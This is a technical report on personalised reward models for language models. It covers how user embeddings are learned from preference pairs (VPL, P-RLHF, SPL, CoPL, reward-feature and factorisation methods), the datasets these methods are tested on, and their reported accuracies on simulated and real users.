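# User embeddings in personalised reward models, and how well they capture individual intent

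## What is a personalised reward model, and what should a user embedding hold?

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to shape large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A personalised reward model can give the same answer a different score for each user. It usually does so using a user embedding (also called a user vector), a short list of numbers that summarises one person's preferences and goes into the reward model along with the prompt and the answer. The embedding is useful only if it helps to predict that person's choices better than a model of the whole population does.

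### From choices to a reward

Training starts from choices. A person sees a prompt x with two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model computes a number for each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave each answer 50%, and about 3 if it gave 95% to the answer the person rejected.

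Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so choices do not determine the absolute level of either reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Anything that adds the same amount to both answers' rewards cancels out, which affects what a user embedding can usefully contain.

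Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt without further training, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Best-of-N suits personalisation because two users can receive different answers from the same N candidates.

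Before putting a reward model to either use, researchers usually test it on pairs held back from training. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that the person chose. This share is called the pairwise accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

### What one shared reward loses

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everyone's pooled choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. If it draws the two answers in proportion to their popularity, every user is unhappy about half the time. The pooled Bradley–Terry reward is almost the same for both answers, because a 51/49 split corresponds to a difference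 in reward of only about 0.04.

Barreto and colleagues then recast the problem as a game. The player picks A or B, a user arrives at random, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the picked answer. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers A, a number that varies from user to user, and let E stand for the average over users. The player's best plan is to back whichever answer is more popular on average, and this earns max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). Now let the user arrive before the pick. The player can back A for users whose z is at least one half and B for the rest, which earns E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The inequality is

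E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

Having met the user never puts a player at a disadvantage, because the player can always ignore that knowledge and back the popular answer. But it may not help either, and the size of any gain depends entirely on how the population splits. Some invented populations show this.

| Population | Expected score before meeting the user | Expected score after meeting the user |
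|---|---|---|
| 51% always choose A, 49% always choose B | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Every user chooses A 51% of the time | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Pooled votes can split 51 to 49 either because users hold firm but opposite preferences or because each user is nearly undecided. Personalisation is as useful as it can be in the first case and useless in the second. It also doesn't help on a single pair of responses if all users favour the same one, even if some favour it more strongly than others. One vote per person can't distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires many choices from the same person, with some consistent pattern across them.

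The inequality also assumes that each user's z is known exactly. A real model has to estimate z from a few past choices, and a bad estimate can steer a user away from a popular answer that would have suited them. So the theorem gives an upper bound on the benefit of personalisation, and experiments are needed to find out how close a model gets to it.

### The user embedding and its possible contents

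A personalised reward model replaces r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, with r(x, y, z_u). Here z_u is the embedding of user u (the letter is customary, and has nothing to do with the probability z in the game above). The Bradley–Terry rule carries over unchanged:

P(A over B, for user u) = sigmoid(r(x, A, z_u) − r(x, B, z_u))

There are several ways to compute a user embedding. Poddar and colleagues infer it from a handful of pairs that the user has already judged, while Barreto and colleagues use the user's weights on scoring functions that all users share. Whatever the method, the vector can hold very different kinds of information, and it need not include a name, an age or a nationality.

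A **general preference** is a tendency of a user that holds across many queries, such as liking short answers or a formal tone. A vector that stays the same from one query to the next is a natural place to store such preferences, but users differ more on some than on others. In the survey for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), participants rated how important various qualities of a language model were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread, so a vector that recorded how much each person cares about facts would do little to tell users apart. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values varied more, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

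**Query-specific intent** is what the user wants from the answer to this query, which may differ from their general preference. Someone who likes brief answers may want every detail when asking about a clause in their tenancy agreement. The formula can account for some of this because the prompt x is also an input. For example, the model may learn in training that users with a certain vector want longer answers to legal questions. But if the same person types the same words on two occasions and wants different things, a model with a fixed user vector will give any particular answer the same score both times.

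Some evidence suggests that general preference and intent differ widely in practice. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities as in the survey, and how much each quality had counted in their choice. Those ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had stated beforehand. The finding is only suggestive because, as Kirk and colleagues note, the conversation topic, the particular models and the task design may all have affected the comparison. One way to design for this gap is to keep separate vectors for general preference and current intent. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that has a long-term vector that carries over between sessions and a short-term vector for the current one, and adds them with fixed weights. This division is similar, although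 the system ranks stored notes about the user instead of scoring answers, and its short-term vector covers a session rather than a single query.

The literature does not use these words consistently. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls correctness, relevance and helpfulness "general preferences" because everyone shares them. In this report, "preference" always means a lasting tendency of one user.

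Finally, a user embedding could hold **facts about topics**, such as that a user often asks about gardening or Python. These facts may well identify the user, but on their own they don't help a reward model predict which answer the user prefers. Both answers to a gardening question are about gardening, so a vector that simply raises the reward for gardening answers raises both rewards equally and leaves the Bradley–Terry difference unchanged. Topics can help indirectly if, for example, people who ask about Python also tend to like terse answers. But the model would then be using a habit of Python users in general, and would not have learned how this particular user differs from the others.

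Topics can be mistaken for preferences because a user's data contains both. The network that Poddar and colleagues use to compute a user's vector takes each past prompt as input along with its answers, so the input includes the user's interests. Kirk and colleagues found that these interests vary between people, with some topics significantly more common among participants of a particular gender, age, region or other background. When users wrote their own prompts, a plot in which their vectors fall into neat clusters is therefore weak evidence that the vectors capture preferences.

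### Known users and new users

Pairwise accuracy means different things depending on whose choices the model has to predict. Barreto and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In intra-user generalisation, the model predicts new choices by people whose earlier choices were in its training data, so it already has a vector for each of them. In inter-user generalisation, the population also includes people who contributed nothing to training. The model has to estimate a vector for each new person from a handful of choices they supply, which is called few-shot adaptation.

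The new-user task is harder and closer to what a deployed product faces. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, say that 5 to 15 preference pairs are typically available per person. The method has to produce a reward function for the user from these pairs, and they test that function on other pairs by the same user. They also reserve half of all users for testing. Accuracy on known users and accuracy on new users measure different things, so the two figures should not be compared directly. According to Barreto and colleagues, Poddar and colleagues tested their method only on known users, although it can in principle handle new ones.

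### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets. A rule or a model makes the choices in some of them, and people make the choices in the rest.

| Dataset | Who chooses | Users | Median choices per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, UF-P-4 | A fixed rule | 2 and 4 | Set by the experimenter |
| PersonalLLM | A weighted mix of ten reward models | As many as one cares to draw | Set by the experimenter |
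| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 | 67 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | Real people | 131 | 7 |

Poddar and colleagues built **UF-P-2 and UF-P-4** from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers with separate scores for several dimensions of quality. In UF-P-2, one artificial user always chooses the more helpful answer and the other always chooses the more honest one. UF-P-4 has four users, each judging by a different dimension. They removed the pairs on which all users agreed or had no preference. In UF-P-2, this leaves only pairs that divide the two users, so a shared reward model cannot beat chance, and the one they trained on the small language model GPT-2 scored 49.84%. A perfect embedding for UF-P-2 therefore needs to hold only one bit of information, which identifies which of the two users is asking.

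**PersonalLLM** (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) allows far more variety. Its dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models, and ten existing reward models scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten random weights, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. These users disagree a good deal, with one answer winning a majority of them on only about half of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues offer the simulated users as a demanding test environment and do not claim that they closely resemble people.

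Both constructions produce simulated users who may be easier to represent with an embedding than real people are. Each user's rule or weights stay the same from one query to the next, so the user has a general preference by design and no intent that could depart from it. PersonalLLM also generates each user's choices from a short vector of weights, so a method that models users as weighted sums is fitting a structure known to be in the data.

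**PRISM**, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held in English with 21 language models in late 2023. The participants chose the subjects and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Every rating carries a pseudonymous ID that links it to the person's survey, which makes personalisation possible. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. As a result, a preference for long or short answers, the stock example of a general preference, could hardly show up in the ratings.

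Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced the **Community Alignment** dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. The figure of 15,000 people often cited with the dataset comes from a separate survey in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues had found that answers sampled in the ordinary way, including PRISM's, express values too similar for people's choices between them to reveal differences in values. They therefore prompted a single model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. Each prompt in PRISM has only one judge, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so differences in topic can't be mistaken for differences in preference when comparing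 their choices on the same prompt.

**Chatbot Arena-Personalized** is the smallest of these datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 of these conversations and kept users with at least five votes. They then kept questions that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and finally pairs of answers on which five language models acting as judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 users and 1,338 pairs. The last filter selects difficult pairs, but disagreement among the judge models is only a proxy for disagreement among people.

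Some researchers also base simulated users on real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o each PRISM participant's survey profile and had it rank models in that person's place, alongside an experiment with human participants, to check whether the substitution is valid. Choices a model makes this way count as simulated here, even though the profiles come from real people.

Nobody knows in advance whether a real person has a stable preference that the vector could capture. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) recovered individual preferences that they had planted in synthetic data. But on real data from PRISM and Community Alignment, their per-user terms did not reliably improve predictions beyond what preferences shared across the population already gave.

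## How is a user's history encoded as a vector?

The most direct method is to store a vector for each user in a table. Training adjusts each vector to help predict that user's choices, and the model looks it up whenever the user returns. This works for people in the training data, but the table has no vectors for anyone else. Other designs compute a user's vector from their choices, or combine the vectors of people who made similar choices.

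### A stored vector for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call their version personalised RLHF, or P-RLHF. They build the vector for user u from two parts:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

Here e_0 is a generic vector common to all users, and o_u is the user's personal offset from it. A newcomer has no offset, so the model uses e_0 alone. In a variant for large populations, the model learns a small set of shared vectors, and each user's vector is a weighted mix of them. (A related family of methods weights shared scoring functions instead.)

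The vector enters the language model as a soft prompt, a block of learned numbers placed before the user's message in positions that would normally hold representations of words. If the user has written a profile, its text also goes before the message.

P-RLHF doesn't train a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices directly. The trained model still implies a reward for each answer:

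r(x, y, e_u) = β log(π(y | x, e_u) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the personalised model, π₀ is the model before this training and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward for user u if the training has made it more probable for that user. (The full expression has one more term, but it is the same for both answers and cancels.) Every recorded choice enters the loss twice, once with the user's own vector and once with e_0. The second use keeps e_0 a fair summary of everybody, so a newcomer gets roughly what ordinary DPO would have produced.

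The method worked very well on simulated users. Li and colleagues took ten annotators of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the trained model correctly produced empty answers, the shortest possible, although the training data contained no empty summaries. In a second test, six simulated users had preferences such as concise or unfriendly answers. P-RLHF beat ordinary DPO in about 91% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. In 70% of comparisons, it also beat the starting model with the user's true preference written into the prompt, although some of that margin may come from P-RLHF's extra training.

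The evidence from PRISM is harder to interpret. The training choices came from real participants, but GPT-4o stood in for the participants in the test, which covered 76 conversation turns from 20 people. It preferred P-RLHF's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model, which was also given the participants' profiles, in 62% to 66% of cases. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so a win rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that P-RLHF did better. Ten of the 20 people were absent from training, so the model had only the generic vector and the written profile for them, and any advantage there can't come from a stored history. A version without the profiles won 51% of comparisons for the same 20 people and 65% in a larger sample of 70, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on who is in the sample.

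### An encoder that reads past comparisons

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, stores no vector for anyone. It treats the user's vector z as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes but that would help to explain the choices. A neural network called the encoder infers z from comparisons the user has already made. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

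1. A language model converts each past prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. A small network reads the chosen and rejected answers of each pair together, and an attention layer pools all the pairs into one summary.
3. From the summary, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of z. The mean is its best estimate and the variance its uncertainty. Someone who has judged only pairs on which everybody agrees should get a large variance.
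4. Training draws z at random from the resulting bell curve and appends it to the representation of a new answer. Another small network, the decoder, turns the two into a reward.

The decoder in step 4 has to be nonlinear. A linear decoder would compute one number from the answer and another from z, then add them. The number from z would be the same for both answers, so it would cancel out of the Bradley–Terry difference, however much information z contained about the user. z can affect the predicted preference only if it changes how the decoder weighs the features of an answer.

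The encoder and decoder train together, to maximise

E[log P(choice | z)] − β · KL(q(z | history) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures fit: it is high when the model gives high probability to the choices the user made. The second is a penalty. Here q is the encoder's bell curve for this user, and p is the prior, a curve that describes a user about whom nothing is known, usually with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q departs from p. For a single coordinate and this prior, it equals

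½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ² = 1. For a fairly confident estimate that the coordinate is near 1, with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, it is about 0.82. Any definite estimate about a user therefore adds to the loss, and the encoder learns to make one only if it improves the fit by more than that. The weight β (unrelated to the β in DPO) scales the penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users and keeps their vectors in a region that the prior covers.

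Poddar and colleagues found that, as the datasets grew, the encoder learned well only when they paired each training choice with four or eight different samples of the same user's history.

VPL's results were state of the art in 2024. On UF-P-2, where a shared reward model can do no better than chance, VPL scored 74.75% with GPT-2 and 76.41% with the larger Llama-2-7B. On UF-P-4 it scored 61.49%, against 53.48% for a shared model. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the answers in each test user's history were reversed. Reversing half, which leaves no information in the history, brought it down to the shared model's level. VPL also did no worse than the shared model when the data contained only one type of user (77.16% against 77.04%).

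All of these users were simulated, and their histories came from a fixed pool of survey questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. β is listed as zero for the UltraFeedback runs, so the penalty was switched off in the experiments that gave VPL its best-known language results. These results support the idea of inferring a vector from a few comparisons, but they don't test the full objective.

### Why the scale of a user's reward is undetermined

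A user's choices do not determine the absolute level of their rewards or, often, their scale, meaning the size of the gaps between rewards.

If a user would pick A over B 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 fits best, and enough repeated choices would reveal it. But preference data normally contain one verdict per pair, and a simulated user who follows a fixed rule would choose the same way every time. For such a user, a larger gap always fits better, so the final size depends on incidental matters such as the length of training. A real person's choices are less consistent, but eight verdicts give only a rough idea of how consistent they are. As a result, the rewards for one value of z can be many times larger than those for another.

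Differences in reward scale between users don't affect how the model ranks two answers for the same user, so pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal them. They matter when developers train one system to serve many users, because the users with the largest rewards dominate the training. If an answer gets a reward of 3 for one person and 2 for another, developers also can't conclude that the first person likes it more.

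Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with a probability. They compare each option with a large sample of alternatives and average the predicted chance that the user would prefer it. This average lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the user's raw rewards. The rescaling improved the success rate in simulated robot tasks where they trained one controller for users with different goals.

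### When the reward model ignores the vector

Training VPL can produce a decoder that ignores z, a failure called posterior collapse that is well known in other models of the same family. The decoder receives the whole prompt and answer, so it can learn what most users like without using z. Early in training, z is mostly noise, and the decoder may learn to ignore it. The encoder then has no effect on the fit, and only the penalty still influences it. The penalty is smallest when the encoder outputs the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, for every history, so the "personalised" model becomes a shared one.

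Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse in VPL. When they replaced a user's z with random noise from the prior, the predicted probabilities of the user's choices hardly changed in collapsed runs. They also counted active units, the coordinates of the mean that vary noticeably from one history to another. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three penalty weights they tried, and its accuracy was about 57%, about the same as with a shared reward.

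A user encoder needs active units, but having them doesn't guarantee that its vectors help predict choices. On UF-P-2, with one penalty weight, around 90% of VPL's units were active, so its vectors differed between histories. These differences barely helped predict choices, though. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL's accuracy was 62.37%, compared with 62.25% for the shared reward.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and neither isolates why VPL did so much better in its original tests. The penalty was off in the original runs. The data also differ. A shared model can't score 62% on pairs on which two equally common users always disagree, so Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2 must include pairs on which the users agree. Agreement makes collapse more likely, because a shared reward can then explain much of the data without z. In the original UF-P-2, a model could beat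 chance only by using z.

The word "collapse" is also used for a separate problem, numerical failure during training. In the 2026 paper *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated control tasks. This can happen even when a model hasn't learned to ignore the user.

### Guiding the encoder with reversed choices

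Kim and Kim's remedy begins with an imaginary opposite. They take a user's history, exchange the chosen and rejected answer in every pair, and run the encoder again. In a healthy run on a toy dataset about pets, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, neither moved. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to show the healthy pattern. The main part of the added loss is

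½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two means. If reversing every choice leaves the mean untouched, the cosine is 1 and so is the loss. If the mean points the opposite way, the loss is 0. A second part, with a smaller weight, rewards the encoder for keeping the variance unchanged.

The loss doesn't require vectors to differ between users, because it compares each user only with their own mirror image. Suppose everyone prefers accurate answers. A vector that recorded only this preference would be the same for all real users and reversed for all the imaginary ones, which would satisfy the loss perfectly. The model still has to learn the differences between users by fitting their choices.

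SPL has two further components. The first, a normalising flow, reshapes the bell curve into a more complicated distribution in two steps. The encoder also summarises the history as c and the reversed history as c_swap. The flow shifts z using half the difference between these summaries, which changes sign when the history is reversed, and stretches z using half their sum, which stays the same. This is meant to keep information about which answers the user chose separate from background information.

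The second component, adaptive conditioning, changes how z is combined with the answer's representation e. VPL appends z to e. SPL uses z to compute a multiplier γ(z) and an offset b(z) for every coordinate of e, and passes on γ(z) · e + b(z). The multiplier lets a user's vector directly strengthen or weaken particular features of an answer. According to Kim and Kim, it also lets the decoder rely on z when the history is clear and move back towards the shared reward when it is not.

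With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SPL scored 62.21% on UF-P-4, against 57.14% for VPL and 57.40% for a shared reward. On UF-P-2 it scored only about one point higher than either. The users were again simulated.

In ablations, where Kim and Kim remove components one at a time, the flow matters more than the method's name suggests. On UF-P-4 with the 8-billion-parameter model, the mirror loss and the adaptive conditioning didn't prevent collapse, either separately or together. The flow alone reached 59.10% accuracy, and adding either of the other two raised this to about 62%. But the flow uses the reversed history, so these results don't show that reversal is unimportant. The mirror loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%.

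Adaptive conditioning helped with noisy data. After Kim and Kim reversed 25% of the choices at random, SPL with the smaller model scored 61.41% with the conditioning and 58.08% without it. The vectors had not collapsed without it, and over 80% of the units were active. Very short histories were harder, and with two to four comparisons per user, SPL scored 58.12%, only about a point above a shared reward.

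### Borrowing from similar users

VPL and SPL encode each user's history separately. Recommendation systems for films or shopping usually use collaborative filtering instead, which predicts what a person will like from the tastes of people who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to reward models.

The difficulty is that two users seldom judge the same pair. In the main simulation, 10,000 users each judge 8 of 25,993 pairs, so any two users have about a 0.25% chance of sharing at least one pair. But each pair has about three judges on average, so users with no pair in common are linked through chains of users who each share a pair with the next.

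Choi and colleagues represent users' choices as a graph. Every user and every answer is a node, with positive edges linking users to the answers they chose and negative edges linking them to the answers they rejected. All nodes start with random vectors. Each of four rounds updates a user's vector using the vectors of the answers linked to it, with separate learned weights for chosen and rejected answers, and updates the answers' vectors from their users' vectors in the same way. After two rounds, a user's vector contains information from other users who chose or rejected the same answers. The inner product of a user's vector and an answer's vector is the answer's score for that user, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the whole graph on the recorded choices.

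The graph can only score answers that are already in it, so a language model is needed to score new ones. In CoPL, the user's vector selects which parameters the language model uses and is not part of the language model's input. The model has one small set of weight adjustments that applies to all users, and eight alternative sets called experts. A gating network takes the user's vector as input and activates one expert in each layer that has experts. Users with the same preferences tended to get the same expert.

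CoPL performed much better than the alternatives on UF-P-4, where each user judged 16 pairs. The table also includes earlier experiments on UF-P-4, but its rows use different language models and versions of the data, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Language model | One shared reward | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | |
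| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | SPL: 62.2% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 56.2% | 56.0% | CoPL: 62.6% |

The gain comes from how CoPL learns the vectors, and very little from the experts. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph's vectors with ordinary stored ones, accuracy dropped to 56.75%. When they kept the graph but fed the vector to the model as an extra input token, accuracy was still about 62%.

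They also split the UF-P-2 pairs into pairs on which the two user types agree and pairs on which they differ. VPL scored 72.73% on the first group and 50.26% on the second, so it succeeded almost entirely by predicting preferences that both types share. On the pairs where the types differ, CoPL came close to an "oracle" that was given each user's type and had a separate reward model for each type.

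But the oracle scored only 64.53% on UF-P-2 and 61.52% on UF-P-4, while the graph was 85% and 90% accurate at predicting unrecorded choices between answers it already contained. So in this simulation, the vectors held a lot of information about the users, and the harder task was to recognise from the text of a new answer whether it had the quality a user wanted, a problem that a better user vector would not solve. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small for this task.

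### What a new user has to supply

| Design | What the newcomer supplies | How the vector arises |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | Nothing, or a written profile | The generic vector; a personal one needs further training |
| VPL | 2 to 8 answers to survey questions | One pass through the encoder |
| SPL | The same kind of comparisons | A pass with the real choices and another with them reversed |
| CoPL | 8 or 16 choices between answers already in the graph | A weighted average of similar users' vectors |

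P-RLHF can serve a new user immediately, but it has no personal preferences to work from unless the user writes some down. To test stored-vector models fairly, Choi and colleagues fitted a new vector to each new user's choices with 50 optimisation steps. An encoder doesn't need this fitting because it is already trained to turn histories into vectors, but the same network has to suit every user. *VISTA* (2026), a system that steers a language model using a few survey answers, combines the two approaches. It trains an encoder with SPL's mirror loss, then adjusts each user's mean for 100 further steps on that user's answers.

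CoPL computes a newcomer's vector without optimisation, as a weighted average of existing users' vectors. It first finds users who chose some of the same answers as the newcomer, then gives most weight to those whose vectors best predict all the newcomer's choices. A user whose total log-probability is higher by just 0.1 counts about four times as much. With 100 simulated newcomers on UF-P-4, each supplying 16 choices, this method scored 61.62%. A plain average of the same neighbours scored 59.91%, and optimising a fresh vector in CoPL's graph scored 59.24%. In the same test, P-RLHF-style stored vectors scored 56.42%, VPL 54.03% and a shared reward 55.65%. With a larger language model, VPL scored 58.49% and the shared reward 57.02%.

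These conditions suit CoPL unusually well. The simulated population has only four types of user, so a newcomer can be matched with about 2,500 users who have identical preferences, whereas real people may have only approximate matches. The method also requires different people to judge the same answers. In PRISM, only one person judges each prompt, so the graph would split into a separate part for each participant, with no neighbours to average. Community Alignment has this overlap, at least on the prompts that many people judged.

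## How can shared reward features be weighted for each user?

Shared reward features are another way to use one person's choices to predict another's. A reward feature is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, for example for how brief or formal the answer is. The model learns a set of features from everyone's choices, and a user's vector is a list of weights on those features. Unlike CoPL's graph, this approach doesn't in principle need different people to judge the same answers, because two people who have never seen the same answer can both help to train a feature for formality.

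### The linear model

The reward for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of its feature scores:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network with d outputs, one per feature, and w_u holds user u's d weights. With this reward, the Bradley–Terry rule becomes

P(A over B, for user u) = sigmoid(w_u · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality. Answer A scores (0.8, 0.2) and answer B scores (0.3, 0.9), so A minus B is (0.5, −0.7). A user with weights (1.0, −0.5) likes brevity and dislikes formality. The reward difference is 1.0 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.7) = 0.85, so the probability of choosing A is about 0.70. For a user with weights (−0.2, 1.0), the difference is −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8, and the probability is about 0.31. A shared reward that used the average of their weights, (0.4, 0.25), would give a probability of about 0.51 for both users, which reflects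 neither user's preference.

Developers first train φ together with the weights of all training users, then freeze φ and fit only the d weights for each new user. Each of the new user's past choices provides d known score differences and a label showing which response they preferred, so ordinary logistic regression can fit the weights. The loss is convex in the weights, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one.

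If a newcomer in the example starts with weights (0, 0) and picks A over B, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.25, −0.35). The step raises the weight on brevity and lowers the weight on formality, because the choice doesn't show which of the two mattered. Having the user choose between two equally brief answers that differ in formality would help to separate them.

### The reward-feature model

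Barreto and colleagues call this design a reward-feature model, or RFM. They replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, with d outputs and trained the whole network along with the raters' weights. Each rater needs only an anonymous ID in the data and doesn't have to explain why they preferred an answer. Too few features can't express the differences between raters, while too many can turn the model into a separate reward model for each rater, with features of little use for anyone else.

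For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues invented users who either like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, or the share of its words that also occur in the prompt. This gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. RFM received only the users' choices and had to learn its own features. The table shows accuracy on 500 new users after training on 60 users and then receiving ten choices from each new user.

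| Model | Accuracy on new simulated users |
|---|---|
| One shared reward | 62.6% |
| The shared reward's internal features, reweighted for each user | 62.9% |
| A small network on top, retrained together with the new users' weights | 55.4% |
| RFM with 32 features | 70.5% |

The third row suggests that freezing φ helps because ten choices per person are too few to train a network with so many parameters. Even 100 choices raised that network's accuracy only to 57.1%. Barreto and colleagues take the second row as a sign that features learned without rater IDs miss the differences between people. The result could also reflect a lack of data, since the reweighted model had 1,024 weights to fit for each user, compared with RFM's 32, and ten choices may be too few for that.

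Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's past choices to two 2024 large language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked them to predict the next one. Both performed at about chance. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own idea of a good answer, which depends little on features such as adverbs or vowels. In a further test with a simulated user who always chose the more helpful answer, Gemini's accuracy was 63% with no examples and 62% with ten.

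These users suit RFM particularly well because each one chooses by a weighted sum of fixed properties, which is also how RFM models preferences. A less favourable test used existing reward models as the users. Barreto and colleagues trained RFM on all but one and adapted it to the remaining one with 50 choices. RFM matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. The test covers only contested pairs, because they had dropped those on which two or fewer "users" disagreed with the majority. On UF-P-4, with known users, RFM scored 61.61%, practically the same as VPL in its original tests.

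### Factorising a matrix of users and pairs

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arrived at the same linear model independently and call it PReF. They begin with a matrix that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Suppose an entry is +1 if the user chose the first answer of the pair and −1 if they chose the second:

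| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Multiplying one number per user (1, 1, −1) by one number per pair (1, 1, −1, −1) reproduces all twelve verdicts. Real matrices are noisy and mostly empty, and require several numbers for each user and each pair. The user's numbers are the weights, and the pair's numbers are the differences between the two answers' feature scores. A neural network learns to compute the feature scores from the text, so the model can also score answers that aren't in the matrix.

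Learning the features and users' weights together is much harder than fitting a new user's weights. The loss is not convex when both can change, and training can settle on uninformative user weights. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best approximation of a matrix with a given number of factors. They then improve it by maximising the likelihood of the choices, with a penalty on the squared length of each user's weight vector. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

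The article's simulated population, called Attributes, has 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking concise answers or liking informal ones. A language model makes choices on their behalf. After five choices from each new user, VPL was level with PReF. After 20, PReF scored 85, VPL 80 and PAL (described below) 61. The article describes these figures as a measure of prediction in one place and as win rates in another, but 50 means no benefit on either measure.

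PReF needs several users to judge the same pairs, but PRISM has no such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add judgements for about 50 users per prompt, so their PRISM results also come from simulated users. On these data, using more than six features improved accuracy little when each new user supplied 40 choices.

They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, using features learned from the simulated Attributes users. For each of 30 prompts, volunteers chose between two answers. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices. In the other 15, volunteers compared an answer from GPT-4o with a version of it personalised using those weights. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that features from simulated users can be of some use with real people. But the study did not test answers adapted to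 the average volunteer or to a different volunteer, so some of the gain may come from qualities that most volunteers liked.

### Weights that can't be negative

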